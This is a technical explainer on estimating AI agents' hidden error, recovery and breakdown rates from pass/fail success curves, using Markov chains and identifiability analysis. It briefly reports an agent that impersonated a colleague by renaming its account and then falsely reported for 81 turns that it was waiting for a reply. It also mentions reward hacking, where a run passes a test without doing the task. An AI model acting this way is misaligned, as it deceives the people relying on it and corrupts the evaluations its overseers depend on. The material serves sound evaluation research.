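# Identifying hidden error and recovery rates of AI agents from success data

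## The hidden error-recovery chain and the success curve

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as editing a file or querying a website, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. Evaluators usually test agents by giving them many tasks and recording whether each run succeeds. The share of successes plotted against task length is the agent's success curve, which normally falls as tasks get longer. These data omit what happened during each run, so a run with no errors counts the same as a run with three repaired errors. The problem is to infer from the curve how often the agent errs, how often it repairs an error, and how often an error becomes fatal.

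Agents with quite different error and recovery rates can have the same success curve. For example, a hypothetical error-prone agent makes an error on 3% of the steps it takes while on track and corrects five errors in six. A hypothetical low-error agent makes an error on 0.5% of such steps but corrects only one in thirteen. With the exact rates given below, both avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps in 63.9% of runs, and their curves match at every other length too.

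A developer still needs to know which agent is which. If an update removed the ability to correct errors and changed nothing else, survival over 100 steps would drop from 63.9% to 11.0% for the error-prone agent, but only to 61.6% for the low-error agent. Errors can also do harm before the agent repairs them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can reset a test database but cannot unsend a message. Over 100 steps, the error-prone agent makes 2.2 errors on average and the low-error agent makes 0.4.

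### The three states

A Markov chain models something that moves in steps between a fixed set of states, where the chances of the next move depend only on the present state. Wang and colleagues model an agent's run as a Markov chain whose states are hidden, because the evaluator sees only the final grade. A run is in the clean state while it is on track, in the error state while it carries an uncorrected error, and in the failed state once it can no longer recover. Every run starts in the clean state. The failed state is absorbing, meaning a run never leaves it.

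Three rates govern the moves. The error rate q is the chance per step of going from clean to error, the recovery rate r is the chance per step of going from error back to clean, and the breakdown rate b is the chance per step of going from error to failed. For the error-prone agent, whose rates serve as the worked example throughout, the transition matrix is:

| From | To clean | To error | To failed |
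|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q = 0.97 | q = 0.03 | 0 |
| Error | r = 0.25 | 1 − r − b = 0.70 | b = 0.05 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The values in this example are illustrative, not measured. One agent has r = 0.25 and b = 0.05. Its recovery probability, the chance that it eventually corrects an error before the run fails for good, is r/(r + b) = 0.25/0.30, or five in six. The low-error agent has q = 0.005, r = 0.025 and b = 0.30.

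A coding agent with the rates in the worked example has five steps to repair a program. At step 1 it opens the right file and stays clean (probability 0.97). At step 2 it edits the wrong function and enters the error state (0.03). At step 3 it writes more code on top of the bad edit and remains in error (0.70). At step 4 it runs the tests, sees them fail and reverts its changes, which returns it to clean (0.25). At step 5 it makes the correct edit (0.97). The probability of this path is 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.97, or about 0.005. If the agent had instead destroyed the only copy of the file at step 4 (0.05), the run would have failed permanently. The evaluator records only "pass" for the repaired run.

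It is not always clear which state a real run is in. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. We can tell when the error happened, but we have to choose whether to model the run as staying in the error state until time ran out or as already being unrecoverable.

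Some evidence supports treating the time after an error as a separate state. In findings collected by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4's edits in a coding scaffold eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They caution that harder tasks may explain part of such a gap, since they produce both more failed edits and less success afterwards.

The hazard is the chance of failing at the next step, given success up to that point. In the worked chain it is zero at step 1, because a clean run must enter the error state before it can fail. At step 2 it is 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015. A run can fail at exactly step 3 by erring at step 2, or by erring at step 1 and staying in error, with total probability 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.002505. For the low-error agent, the same calculations give 0.005 × 0.30 = 0.0015 and 0.995 × 0.005 × 0.30 + 0.005 × 0.675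 × 0.30 = 0.002505, so the two agents match from the start. The worked chain's hazard levels off near 0.0046 within about fifteen steps. By then, roughly 9.2% of the surviving runs are in the error state, and 5% of those fail at each step.

### What counts as a success

A run that stops in the error state is the awkward case for a grader. Under survival scoring, a run of N steps counts as a success if it has not reached the failed state. Under clean-finish scoring, it counts only if it ends in the clean state. The lenient-pass probability g covers the ground between them: it is the chance that a run ending in the error state still gets a pass. In general,

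success(N) = P(clean after N steps) + g × P(error after N steps),

with g = 0 for clean-finish scoring and g = 1 for survival scoring. After 100 steps of the worked chain, 58.0% of runs are clean, 5.9% are in error and 36.1% have failed. The success rate is therefore 58.0%, 61.0% or 63.9% for g of 0, 0.5 or 1. The exact match between the two agents holds under survival scoring; with clean-finish scoring the low-error agent scores 62.9% at 100 steps against 58.0% for the error-prone one.

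Judging a run only by whether it crashed is survival scoring. Running unit tests at the end is much closer to clean-finish scoring, and g is then the chance that the tests miss the remaining errors. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) checked the end state differently for different tasks. They ran modified code through test suites, and they compared processed documents with reference files or validated their format. For web research, they accepted partial matches on names and ranges for quantities. A format check passes a wrong value in the right format, so g is probably well above zero for some of these tasks and near zero for others.

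METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI agents, also scores runs automatically. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (last updated May 2026) reports that agents did substantially worse in follow-up work that scored them holistically. This is consistent with a g above zero, though holistic reviewers may also expect things that weren't part of the task. METR's reviewers check runs flagged for reward hacking (passing the test without doing the task) and rescore them where necessary, which should lower g.

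Some grades have little to do with the agent's state. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs from one public collection of failures, a model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness (the program that runs the agents) then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. No choice of g can correct for this, so an evaluator would do better to separate such runs before fitting.

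### Published success curves

METR's data prompted the question of what a success curve implies about recovery. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, runs each agent six times per task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. Each model's curve is defined by h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β, which sets the steepness. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the task length at which the success rate falls to p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

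Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that one number does roughly as well. If an agent has a constant hazard of failure for each minute of human task time, its success rate decays exponentially with task length, and the half-life T is the curve's only parameter: success(t) = 2^(−t/T). Doubling the task length squares the success rate. The length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the 80% and 50% lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

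We would expect a constant hazard if a long task were a string of subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole. Ord tentatively inferred from this that current agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". Humans seemed to do better. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at twelve hours, where a constant hazard predicts about 6%. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but added that pooling people of different ability would also flatten the curve.

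The worked chain is a counterexample to the inference about agents. It corrects five of every six errors, but its success curve under survival scoring is almost exponential. Success falls to 80% at about 51 steps and to 50% at about 153, a ratio of 0.34. A roughly constant hazard is therefore consistent with frequent recovery. Ord has since concluded that the hazard declines with task length, which raises separate problems of interpretation.

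Khanal and colleagues provide a broader set of curves. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three attempts per task under each of two scaffolds, and completed 23,392 episodes. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that passed under the simpler scaffold, in which the model reasons, acts and observes in a loop.

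| Human time for the task | Mean of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3 | 92.9 | 75.8 |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8 | 92.9 | 47.5 |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5 | 84.8 | 22.2 |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1 | 79.8 | 34.3 |

Under survival scoring, no single chain can produce the small rise at the end, because a failed run stays failed. The rise must come from sampling noise or from differences between the tasks other than length.

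Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster than independent errors would allow, because a confused agent tends to persist in its error. For Qwen3 30B, they treat a long task as four short ones, predict a success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33%, and observe 22.2%. This argument depends heavily on the choice of four. Even the shortest task in the long group takes a human six times as long as the longest task in the short group, and using six would lower the prediction to 0.758⁶ = 19%, slightly below the observed rate. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. In their pilot, document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length needed 15 to 25.

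*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a more recent study, measures success directly against the number of steps. It tested nine models across 10,664 trajectories, and a constant chance of success per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type. In the most agent-like task, following a hidden trail of links by inspecting one node at a time, DeepSeek V3 succeeded in every run at two and four steps, in 67% at eight and in 27% at sixteen. All the success rates in the paper's table of these results are multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about fifteen runs.

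Mittal describes errors as absorbing, which in the chain means r = 0. The support comes from step-by-step records rather than the success curve. Accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last. That drop does not rule out recovery, because runs accumulate in the error and failed states of any chain that starts clean, even if agents repair most of their errors.

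Both studies used models well behind the current frontier. METR publishes better-known curves for stronger models, but it warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the curves lack reliable data at the long end, where it would be most useful. Averages also hide how much tasks differ. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

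Using one chain to interpret any of these curves assumes that the rates don't depend on task length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested an assumption of this kind on chained arithmetic tasks in which the short task was the first half of the long one. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In that setting, at least, a longer task made the same early steps harder.

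### Identifiability

Suppose an agent has one chance to slip in each task, it slips with probability u, and a slip ruins the task with probability v. The evaluator records only whether each run passes or fails, so the data depend only on the product u × v. If 6% of runs fail, the rates could be u = 0.30 and v = 0.20, or u = 0.10 and v = 0.60. These pairs are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict the same data.

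A quantity is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data of the given kind would determine it exactly. Here the product of u and v is structurally identifiable, but u and v separately are not. Alsammani (2026) calls such a product an identifiable combination in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, using the similar example of a quantity that decays at rate p × q. More runs give a more precise estimate of the product but do not help separate its factors. With 600 failures in 10,000 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the product goes from about 5.5% to 6.5%; with a million runs at the same failure rate, it narrows to between 5.95% and 6.05%. In both cases u could be anything from about 0.06 to 1. Counting the slips in the transcripts would give u, and dividing the product by u would give v. Likewise, under survival scoring, no number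 of passes and failures will distinguish the error-prone agent's error rate of 0.03 from the low-error agent's rate of 0.005.

In an intermediate case, the data narrow the parameters down to a finite list of possible values. If the evaluator knew that u + v = 0.50 as well as u × v = 0.06, the two values would have to be 0.30 and 0.20, but the evaluator couldn't tell which was u and which was v. Alsammani calls such parameters locally but not globally identifiable.

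Practical identifiability concerns how precisely a quantity can be estimated from a realistic amount of data. One failure in 20 runs gives a 95% interval for the product of roughly 0.1% to 25%, which is too wide to be of much use even though the product is structurally identifiable. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) requires a finite confidence interval, which is a sensible test for reaction rates in biology that have no upper limit. Probabilities such as q, r and b lie between 0 and 1, so their intervals are always finite. For them, the test has to be whether the interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand. More runs of the same kind will eventually narrow it if the quantity is structurally identifiable.

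## Working out which rates a success curve determines

A success curve can have hundreds of points, but when a three-state chain produces it, two or three numbers fix them all. In the worked chain under survival scoring, every point after the first two follows from the two points before it:

success(N) = 1.67 × success(N − 1) − 0.6715 × success(N − 2)

The curve starts with success(0) = success(1) = 1. The formula then gives 0.9985 at two steps, 0.995995 at three, and 0.639 at 100. Testing more task lengths improves the estimates of the formula's two coefficients, 1.67 and 0.6715, but doesn't provide a third number. The low-error agent has the same two coefficients, so its curve is identical.

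To find out what a curve determines, we need to find these few numbers and see how they depend on q, r and b. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the chain, with a symbol for each unknown rate.
2. Fix the starting state and the scoring rule.
3. Form the generating function of the success curve.
4. Cancel any factor that its numerator and denominator share.
5. List the coefficients that remain.
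6. Solve for the rates, or for whatever combinations of them the coefficients allow.

### The generating function for a clean start

A generating function writes a list of numbers as one expression by using them as the coefficients of powers of a symbol z. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at every step, its success curve is 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on, and the generating function is 1 + 0.99z + 0.9801z² + … Here z is only a placeholder whose power records the number of steps. Multiplying the series by 1 − 0.99z cancels every term after the first, so the whole series equals 1/(1 − 0.99z), which describes the infinite list using the single coefficient 0.99.

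For the three-state chain, let C be the generating function for the chance that a run is clean after N steps, and E the one for the chance that it is in error. A run is clean now if it was clean one step ago and made no error, or if it was in error and recovered. Each step adds one power of z, and the clean start contributes the 1:

C = 1 + z[(1 − q)C + rE]

E = z[qC + (1 − r − b)E]

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Their solution is C = [1 − z(1 − r − b)]/D and E = qz/D, with the same denominator D in both. The success curve counts every clean run and a share g of the runs in error, so its generating function is C + gE:

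S(z) = [1 − z(1 − r − b − gq)] / [1 − z(2 − q − r − b) + z²(1 − q − r − b + qb)]

In the worked chain the denominator is 1 − 1.67z + 0.6715z². The numerator is 1 − 0.67z under survival scoring, 1 − 0.70z under clean-finish scoring, and 1 − 0.685z if g is 0.5.

Once we have cancelled any shared factors, two fractions of this form produce the same curve only if all their coefficients match. The curve therefore determines the coefficients, and beyond them it contains no information about the rates. Some subtraction turns the three coefficients into simpler combinations:

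- q + r + b, which is 2 minus the first denominator coefficient (2 − 1.67 = 0.33)
- qb, which is 1 minus the first denominator coefficient plus the second (1 − 1.67 + 0.6715 = 0.0015)
- q(1 − g), which is 1 minus the first denominator coefficient plus the numerator coefficient (1 − 1.67 + 0.685 = 0.015 when g is 0.5)

Biologists use the same method on compartment models, which use differential equations to describe material flowing between connected pools. *Linear compartmental models* (2018) defines a coefficient map, the function that takes the parameters to the coefficients, and treats a model as identifiable when that map is one-to-one. *Input-output equations and identifiability of linear ODE models* (2019) proves that if a model has an input and material can get from any compartment to any other, every identifiable quantity can be computed from the coefficients of the model's transfer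 function, the continuous-time analogue of S(z).

### Solving for the rates

Under survival scoring, g is 1, so q(1 − g) is zero whatever the error rate. That leaves two equations, q + r + b = 0.33 and qb = 0.0015, for three unknowns. The error-prone and low-error agents both satisfy them.

Under clean-finish scoring g is 0, so q(1 − g) equals q, which is 0.03 in the worked chain. Dividing 0.0015 by q gives b = 0.05, and subtracting q and b from 0.33 gives r = 0.25. No other set of rates fits, so all three are structurally identifiable.

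The first three points of the clean-finish curve confirm this without a generating function. After one step, a run is clean if it has made no error, which has probability 1 − q = 0.97, so q = 0.03. After two steps, it is clean if it made no error or made one and corrected it, which has probability (1 − q)² + qr = 0.9484. Subtracting 0.97² = 0.9409 leaves qr = 0.0075, and dividing by q gives r = 0.25.

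After three steps there are several ways to be clean:

(1 − q)³ + 2(1 − q)qr + qr(1 − r − b) = 0.932473

The first term covers runs with no error. The middle term covers runs with one clean step either before the error or after the recovery. The last covers runs that made an error on the first step, stayed in error for a step and then recovered. We know q and r, so we can subtract the first two terms, 0.912673 and 0.01455. The remaining 0.00525 equals 0.0075 × (1 − r − b), so 1 − r − b = 0.70 and b = 0.05. The grader gives the same fail to runs in error and runs that can no longer recover, but b still affects the curve because the second group cannot return to clean later.

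That reasoning fails when r is zero. The numerator is then 1 − z(1 − b), and the denominator factors into [1 − z(1 − q)] × [1 − z(1 − b)]. The shared factor cancels, leaving 1/[1 − z(1 − q)], which does not depend on b. With q = 0.03, 4.8% of runs finish 100 steps without an error, whatever the breakdown rate. An evaluator who saw the r = 0 curve could conclude that the agent never recovers but could not tell how long an error takes to become fatal.

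If g is between 0 and 1 and the evaluator knows it, the rates are again identifiable in almost every case. With g = 0.5, the curve gives q(1 − g) = 0.015, so q is 0.03, and the other two rates follow as before. The exceptions occur at particular combinations of rates. Suppose g = 0.5, q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.035, so that the agent corrects 41% of its errors. A factor cancels, and the success curve is a perfect exponential, 0.985 to the power N. The curve still determines q, but any b combined with r = b − 0.015 would fit equally well.

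Structural identifiability assumes that the evaluator can observe the curve at every length, including the shortest. The clean-finish curve of the worked chain is a sum of two decaying terms, roughly 0.921 × 0.9954^N + 0.079 × 0.6746^N. By 15 steps the second term has shrunk to about 0.0002. In practice, tests on longer tasks alone would yield only 0.921 and 0.9954, which are not enough to determine three rates. Short tasks can supply a third number if there are enough runs to measure such a small term.

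The results also depend on the chain chosen in step 1, which has no direct move from clean to failed. A real agent might delete the only copy of a file without having made any earlier mistake. If d is the chance per clean step of such a direct failure, the clean-finish curve determines only q + d, r + b and qr, three numbers for four unknowns. In the worked chain they are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.0075. An agent with q = 0.025, d = 0.005, r = 0.30 and b = 0 has the same values and hence the same curve, but it corrects every error it makes, while the agent in the worked example corrects five in six. Since one direct failure per 200 clean steps can make this much difference, an evaluator who relies on clean-finish data should check some transcripts for direct failures.

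*Identifiability results for several classes of linear compartment models* (2014) gives a similar example with seven parameters and five coefficients, where infinitely many sets of parameters fit. Determining all the unknowns requires at least as many coefficients as unknowns, but having that many is not always enough. Survival scoring has three coefficients for three rates, but its numerator coefficient is always the first denominator coefficient minus 1, so it adds no information.

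### When the grader's leniency is unknown

Evaluators rarely know g, the rate at which their grader passes runs that still contain an error. When g is unknown, the success curve determines only three values, q + r + b, qb and q(1 − g), which are not enough to determine all four unknowns. The agents below all have the same success curve, with 61.0% success at 100 steps.

| Lenient-pass probability g | Error rate q | Recovery rate r | Breakdown rate b | Recovery probability |
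|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.215 | 0.10 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 94% |

Suppose the grader catches only half of the agent's errors, but the evaluator assumes it catches all of them. The fit will be excellent, but the estimated error rate will be half its true value and the estimated breakdown rate will be twice its true value. A grader that misses errors has the same effect on the success curve as an agent that makes fewer of them.

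The curve still sets some limits. Since g cannot be negative, q must be at least 0.015 and b at most 0.10. An evaluator can narrow the range by having careful reviewers examine a sample of final outputs, find those that still contain a correctable error, and count how many of them the grader passed. Even a rough estimate of g helps. If g is between 0.3 and 0.6, the error rate is between 0.021 and 0.0375 and the recovery probability is between 77% and 86%. This assumes that g is the same at every task length. If errors in long tasks are harder to spot, g will rise with length and the formula for S(z) will no longer apply.

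### Chains without a failed state

Some processes have no point of no return. A language model that keeps revising its answer to a question can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse, at any round. Correct then plays the part of the clean state and wrong the part of the error state, and b is zero. Survival scoring is useless here because every run survives. Under clean-finish scoring, the share of correct answers after N steps is

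plateau + (starting share − plateau) × (1 − q − r)^N, where plateau = r/(q + r).

With q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and a clean start, the share falls from 100% towards a plateau of 89.3%, and its distance from the plateau is multiplied by 0.72 at each step. This factor gives q + r = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The plateau equals r/(q + r), so r is 89.3% of 0.28, or 0.25, and q is the remaining 0.03. An unknown g would also prevent us from separating q and r, because the curve would then determine only q + r and q(1 − g).

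The method also fails if the starting share equals the plateau. The curve is then flat and gives the ratio of r to q, but not how fast answers change. Rates of 0.03 and 0.25 produce the same horizontal line as rates of 0.003 and 0.025. *Time Varying Markov Process with Partially Observed Aggregate Data* (2020) contains the equivalent result for a general three-state chain observed through the share in one state. Such a chain has six free transition probabilities, but if the observed share is already stationary, only its stationary value can be identified.

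More detailed counts can get round this. *Consistently Estimating Markov Chains with Noisy Aggregate Data* (2016) proves that, for a stationary chain, the average counts and the covariances between counts at successive times together identify the transition probabilities. For an agent that revises its answers in rounds, an evaluator would take many groups of questions and count the correct answers in each group at two successive rounds. If groups with unusually many correct answers in one round still have unusually many in the next, answers rarely change. The average over all groups would be flat whether answers changed rarely or often.

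### Repeated self-correction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, applied this two-state model to language models that revise their own answers. They asked a model a question and then asked it again over five rounds, each time showing it only its latest answer. Their formula for accuracy after t rounds is

Acc_t = Upp − α^t × (Upp − Acc_0)

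Here CL is the chance that a correct answer stays correct, and CS is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct, so q = 1 − CL and r = CS. Upp is CS/(1 − CL + CS), which is the plateau r/(q + r). α is CL − CS, which equals 1 − q − r.

Yang and colleagues tested eight models, from Llama3-8B to GPT-4 Turbo, on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and question answering, but ran only some of the 64 pairings because of the cost. For each pairing they ran, they measured the starting accuracy, CL and CS from a single round and used them to calculate the whole curve. The calculated curves were close to the accuracy observed over five rounds.

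Yang and colleagues predicted the curve from measured transitions, but an evaluator of agents needs to estimate the transitions from the curve. The algebra allows this, with q = (1 − α)(1 − Upp) and r = (1 − α) × Upp. However, a model that predicts the curve well may still give poor estimates of the rates. If accuracy starts close to the plateau, many pairs of rates predict nearly the same five points, so all of them would fit closely.

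Another of their experiments is better suited to calculating the rates from the accuracy curve. They set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% by choosing the first answers themselves. Accuracy settled at the same value each time, so at least some of the starts must be well away from that plateau. Accuracy after one round equals CL for the 100% start and CS for the 0% start.

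In the model, CL and CS are constant across a whole dataset, although individual questions differ. Questions that an LLM cannot correct should make up a growing share of the wrong answers, so the measured CS should fall from round to round. Yang and colleagues found both quantities nearly constant for Llama3-8B, which suggests that the effect was small in that case, but it could be larger for other LLMs and tasks.

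Anyone who reuses their method should also check the printed formula for estimating CS on multiple-choice questions. It multiplies the chance of choosing each wrong option by the chance of then correcting it, and adds up the results. That sum is the chance of being wrong and then right, so getting CS requires dividing it by the chance of being wrong at first. On a question that the model first answers correctly 80% of the time, leaving out the division would make r five times too small.

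*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) applies the same chain to individual problems, each with its own improvement and degradation probabilities. This avoids averaging over questions of different difficulty but requires many runs on each problem.

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, by Liu and Meng, applies a two-state chain to newer models. Liu and Meng recommend another round only when the ratio of the correction rate to the new-error rate, r/q, exceeds Acc/(1 − Acc), meaning that accuracy is still below the plateau. Self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for o3-mini and by 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it for GPT-5. They showed that the rates depend on the prompt. When they told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first, the chance of spoiling a correct answer fell from 2% to zero, and self-correction raised accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2.

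### A single round of revision

Many evaluations report accuracy before and after just one revision. That gives one equation for two unknowns:

Acc_1 − Acc_0 = (1 − Acc_0) × r − Acc_0 × q

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both kinds of change directly by tracking whether each answer was right before and after revision. The study covers 29 open-weight models and 82 combinations of model and task. The tasks in the table are GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage.

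| Model and task | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | r | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 230 of 1,319 | 567 | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,921 of 3,270 | 2,884 | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 1,220 of 1,319 | 1,216 | 27 | 31 | 27.3% | 2.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSM8K | 533 of 1,319 | 533 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

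Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points despite spoiling almost a fifth of its correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B repaired the same share of its wrong answers and spoiled a much smaller share of its correct ones, but it lost 1.1 points. It started with 89% of its answers correct, so it had many more to spoil than to repair. Ranking the two models by net change would therefore give the wrong order for how likely each is to spoil a correct answer.

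Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo-3-7B both ended with almost the same accuracy they started with. Phi changed 58 answers from right to wrong or the reverse, and OLMo changed none. Zhang's procedure for OLMo partly explains this, because it kept the original answer unless the model explicitly called for a change. Phi ran out of its reasoning budget on 650 first attempts, so its figures describe a model that often had to stop thinking early.

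If only the totals for Llama-3.1-8B were available, the gain of 337 correct answers could mean anything from 337 repairs and no harm to 567 repairs and the loss of all 230 answers that had been correct. The harm rate q could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates bounds of this kind for GPT-4 results published by Huang and colleagues. GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so it must have corrected between 0 and 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17. This puts q between 4.2% and 8.9%, but r could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

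Sometimes knowing how an experiment was run determines rates that the scores alone do not. In a variant of the GPT-4 experiment, the researchers used the true answers to decide which of the model's answers it should revise, and the score rose from 191 to 195. The model never revised a correct answer, so q was zero. As Reitich points out, the model must therefore have corrected exactly four answers.

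Without such a rule, a second round of the same revision would supply the missing equation. With the rates Zhang measured, Llama-3.1-8B should reach 54.7% after two rounds. If it had made the same first-round gain without changing any correct answers to wrong ones, it should reach 60.6%. The comparison is valid only if the rates stay constant and the next result depends only on whether the current answer is right.

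Reitich tested the second of these conditions on a sequence of two different operations. First, one model answered again with the help of another model's solution, and then a third model checked the result. Reitich predicted the combined change from the two separate steps and compared it with the observed change. Within three samples of 600 problems, the average gap was between 0.02 and 0.06, and the largest gap for any one type of problem was 0.13. Gaps of that size could obscure a six-point difference, so a second round is weaker evidence than matched records of individual answers.

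The table summarises what noise-free data determine in each case, for an agent that makes at least some errors.

| Scoring rule and start | What the data determine | Are all the rates identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival scoring, clean start | q + r + b and qb | No |
| Clean-finish scoring, clean start | q, r and b | Yes, unless r = 0, when b is lost |
| Known g between 0 and 1, clean start | q, r and b | Yes, apart from rare coincidences |
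| Unknown g, clean start | q + r + b, qb and q(1 − g) | No |
| Clean-finish scoring, no failed state, start away from the plateau | q and r | Yes |
| Clean-finish scoring, no failed state, start at the plateau | The ratio of r to q | No |
| Accuracy before and after one revision | (1 − Acc_0) × r − Acc_0 × q | No |

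## The trade-off between error frequency and recovery

Under survival scoring, the worked chain's success curve determines only that q + r + b is 0.33 and qb is 0.0015. Choosing an error rate q then fixes the other two rates, b = 0.0015/q and r = 0.33 − q − b. At q = 0.1, for example, b is 0.015 and r is 0.215. Every choice of q that keeps r at zero or above gives exactly the same curve. The table shows five such agents, with the no-recovery agent's rates rounded.

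| Agent | q | b | r | Recovery probability | Average errors in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-recovery | 0.0046 | 0.3254 | 0 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Low-error | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 8% | 0.4 |
| Error-prone (worked example) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 83% | 2.2 |
| High-error | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.215 | 93% | 5.7 |
| Slow-breakdown | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 83% | 2.8 |

Each of the five agents survives 100 steps in 63.9% of runs. The no-recovery agent makes few errors, but each one leads to breakdown, usually within a few steps. On average, the slow-breakdown agent makes an error after about three steps and then carries it for another 33, with only a 0.5% chance of breakdown at each of those steps.

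We can check the first few points by hand. The chance of failing at exactly step 2 is qb, and at exactly step 3 it is qb × (2 − q − r − b), so every agent has the same values as the worked chain, 0.0015 and 0.002505. A failure can follow a repaired error only from step 4 onward. The table gives the probabilities of the four possible paths to failure at step 4, each divided by qb.

| State after steps 1 to 4 | Formula | Low-error | Error-prone | High-error |
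|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, clean, error, failed | (1 − q)² | 0.990025 | 0.9409 | 0.81 |
| Clean, error, error, failed | (1 − q)(1 − r − b) | 0.671625 | 0.679 | 0.693 |
| Error, error, error, failed | (1 − r − b)² | 0.455625 | 0.49 | 0.5929 |
| Error, clean, error, failed | qr | 0.000125 | 0.0075 | 0.0215 |
| Total | | 2.1174 | 2.1174 | 2.1174 |

At step 4, 1% of the high-error agent's failures and 0.006% of the low-error agent's follow a repaired error, but the totals are equal. Multiplying the total by 0.0015 gives a 0.003176 chance of failing at step 4, after which 99.28% of runs have not failed. The later points also match, because each is calculated from the previous two with a formula that depends only on q + r + b and qb.

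### Limits on the rates

The curve rules out some rates. Since the recovery rate r cannot be negative, q + 0.0015/q can be at most 0.33, which puts q between 0.0046 and 0.3254. The same limits apply to b. r lies between 0 and 0.2525, and is highest when q and b are both about 0.0387.

To find the limits on the recovery probability, write it as 1 − b/(r + b) and multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by q:

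recovery probability = 1 − qb / [q × (r + b)]

The curve fixes the numerator. The two factors in the denominator, q and r + b, add up to 0.33, so their product is largest when both are 0.165. The recovery probability can therefore be at most

1 − 4qb/(q + r + b)² = 1 − 0.006/0.1089 = 94.5%.

The lower limit is zero, because the no-recovery agent has the same curve. It is also zero for any other survival curve from this chain with q + r + b no greater than 1, since some agent without recovery always matches it. Even with unlimited data, an evaluator with such a curve could not show that the agent ever corrects an error.

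### Swapping the error and breakdown rates

Exchanging q and b changes neither their sum nor their product, so the curve stays the same. The worked chain, with q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.25, corrects 83% of its errors. An agent with q = 0.05, b = 0.03 and the same r has an identical curve but corrects 89%. The low-error and slow-breakdown agents are also swaps of each other, with recovery probabilities of 8% and 83%, respectively.

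The swap is easiest to understand without recovery. A run then fails after two waits, first for an error and then for the breakdown, and swapping the lengths of the waits doesn't change the total time. In *Hitting Time Distribution for Skip-Free Markov Chains*, Hong and Zhou (2013) prove a general theorem that also covers the other agents in the table. Those agents' failure times have the same distribution as the sum of two independent waits, one for an event with a chance of 0.0046 per step and one for an event with a chance of 0.3254 per step.

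Because of the swap, one extra fact may not be enough to determine the rates. If the evaluator learned that r was 0.25, q and b would have to be 0.03 and 0.05, but in an unknown order. If the evaluator instead learned that the recovery probability was exactly five in six, q could still be either 0.03 or 0.30. Learning q, however, would be enough to determine the other rates.

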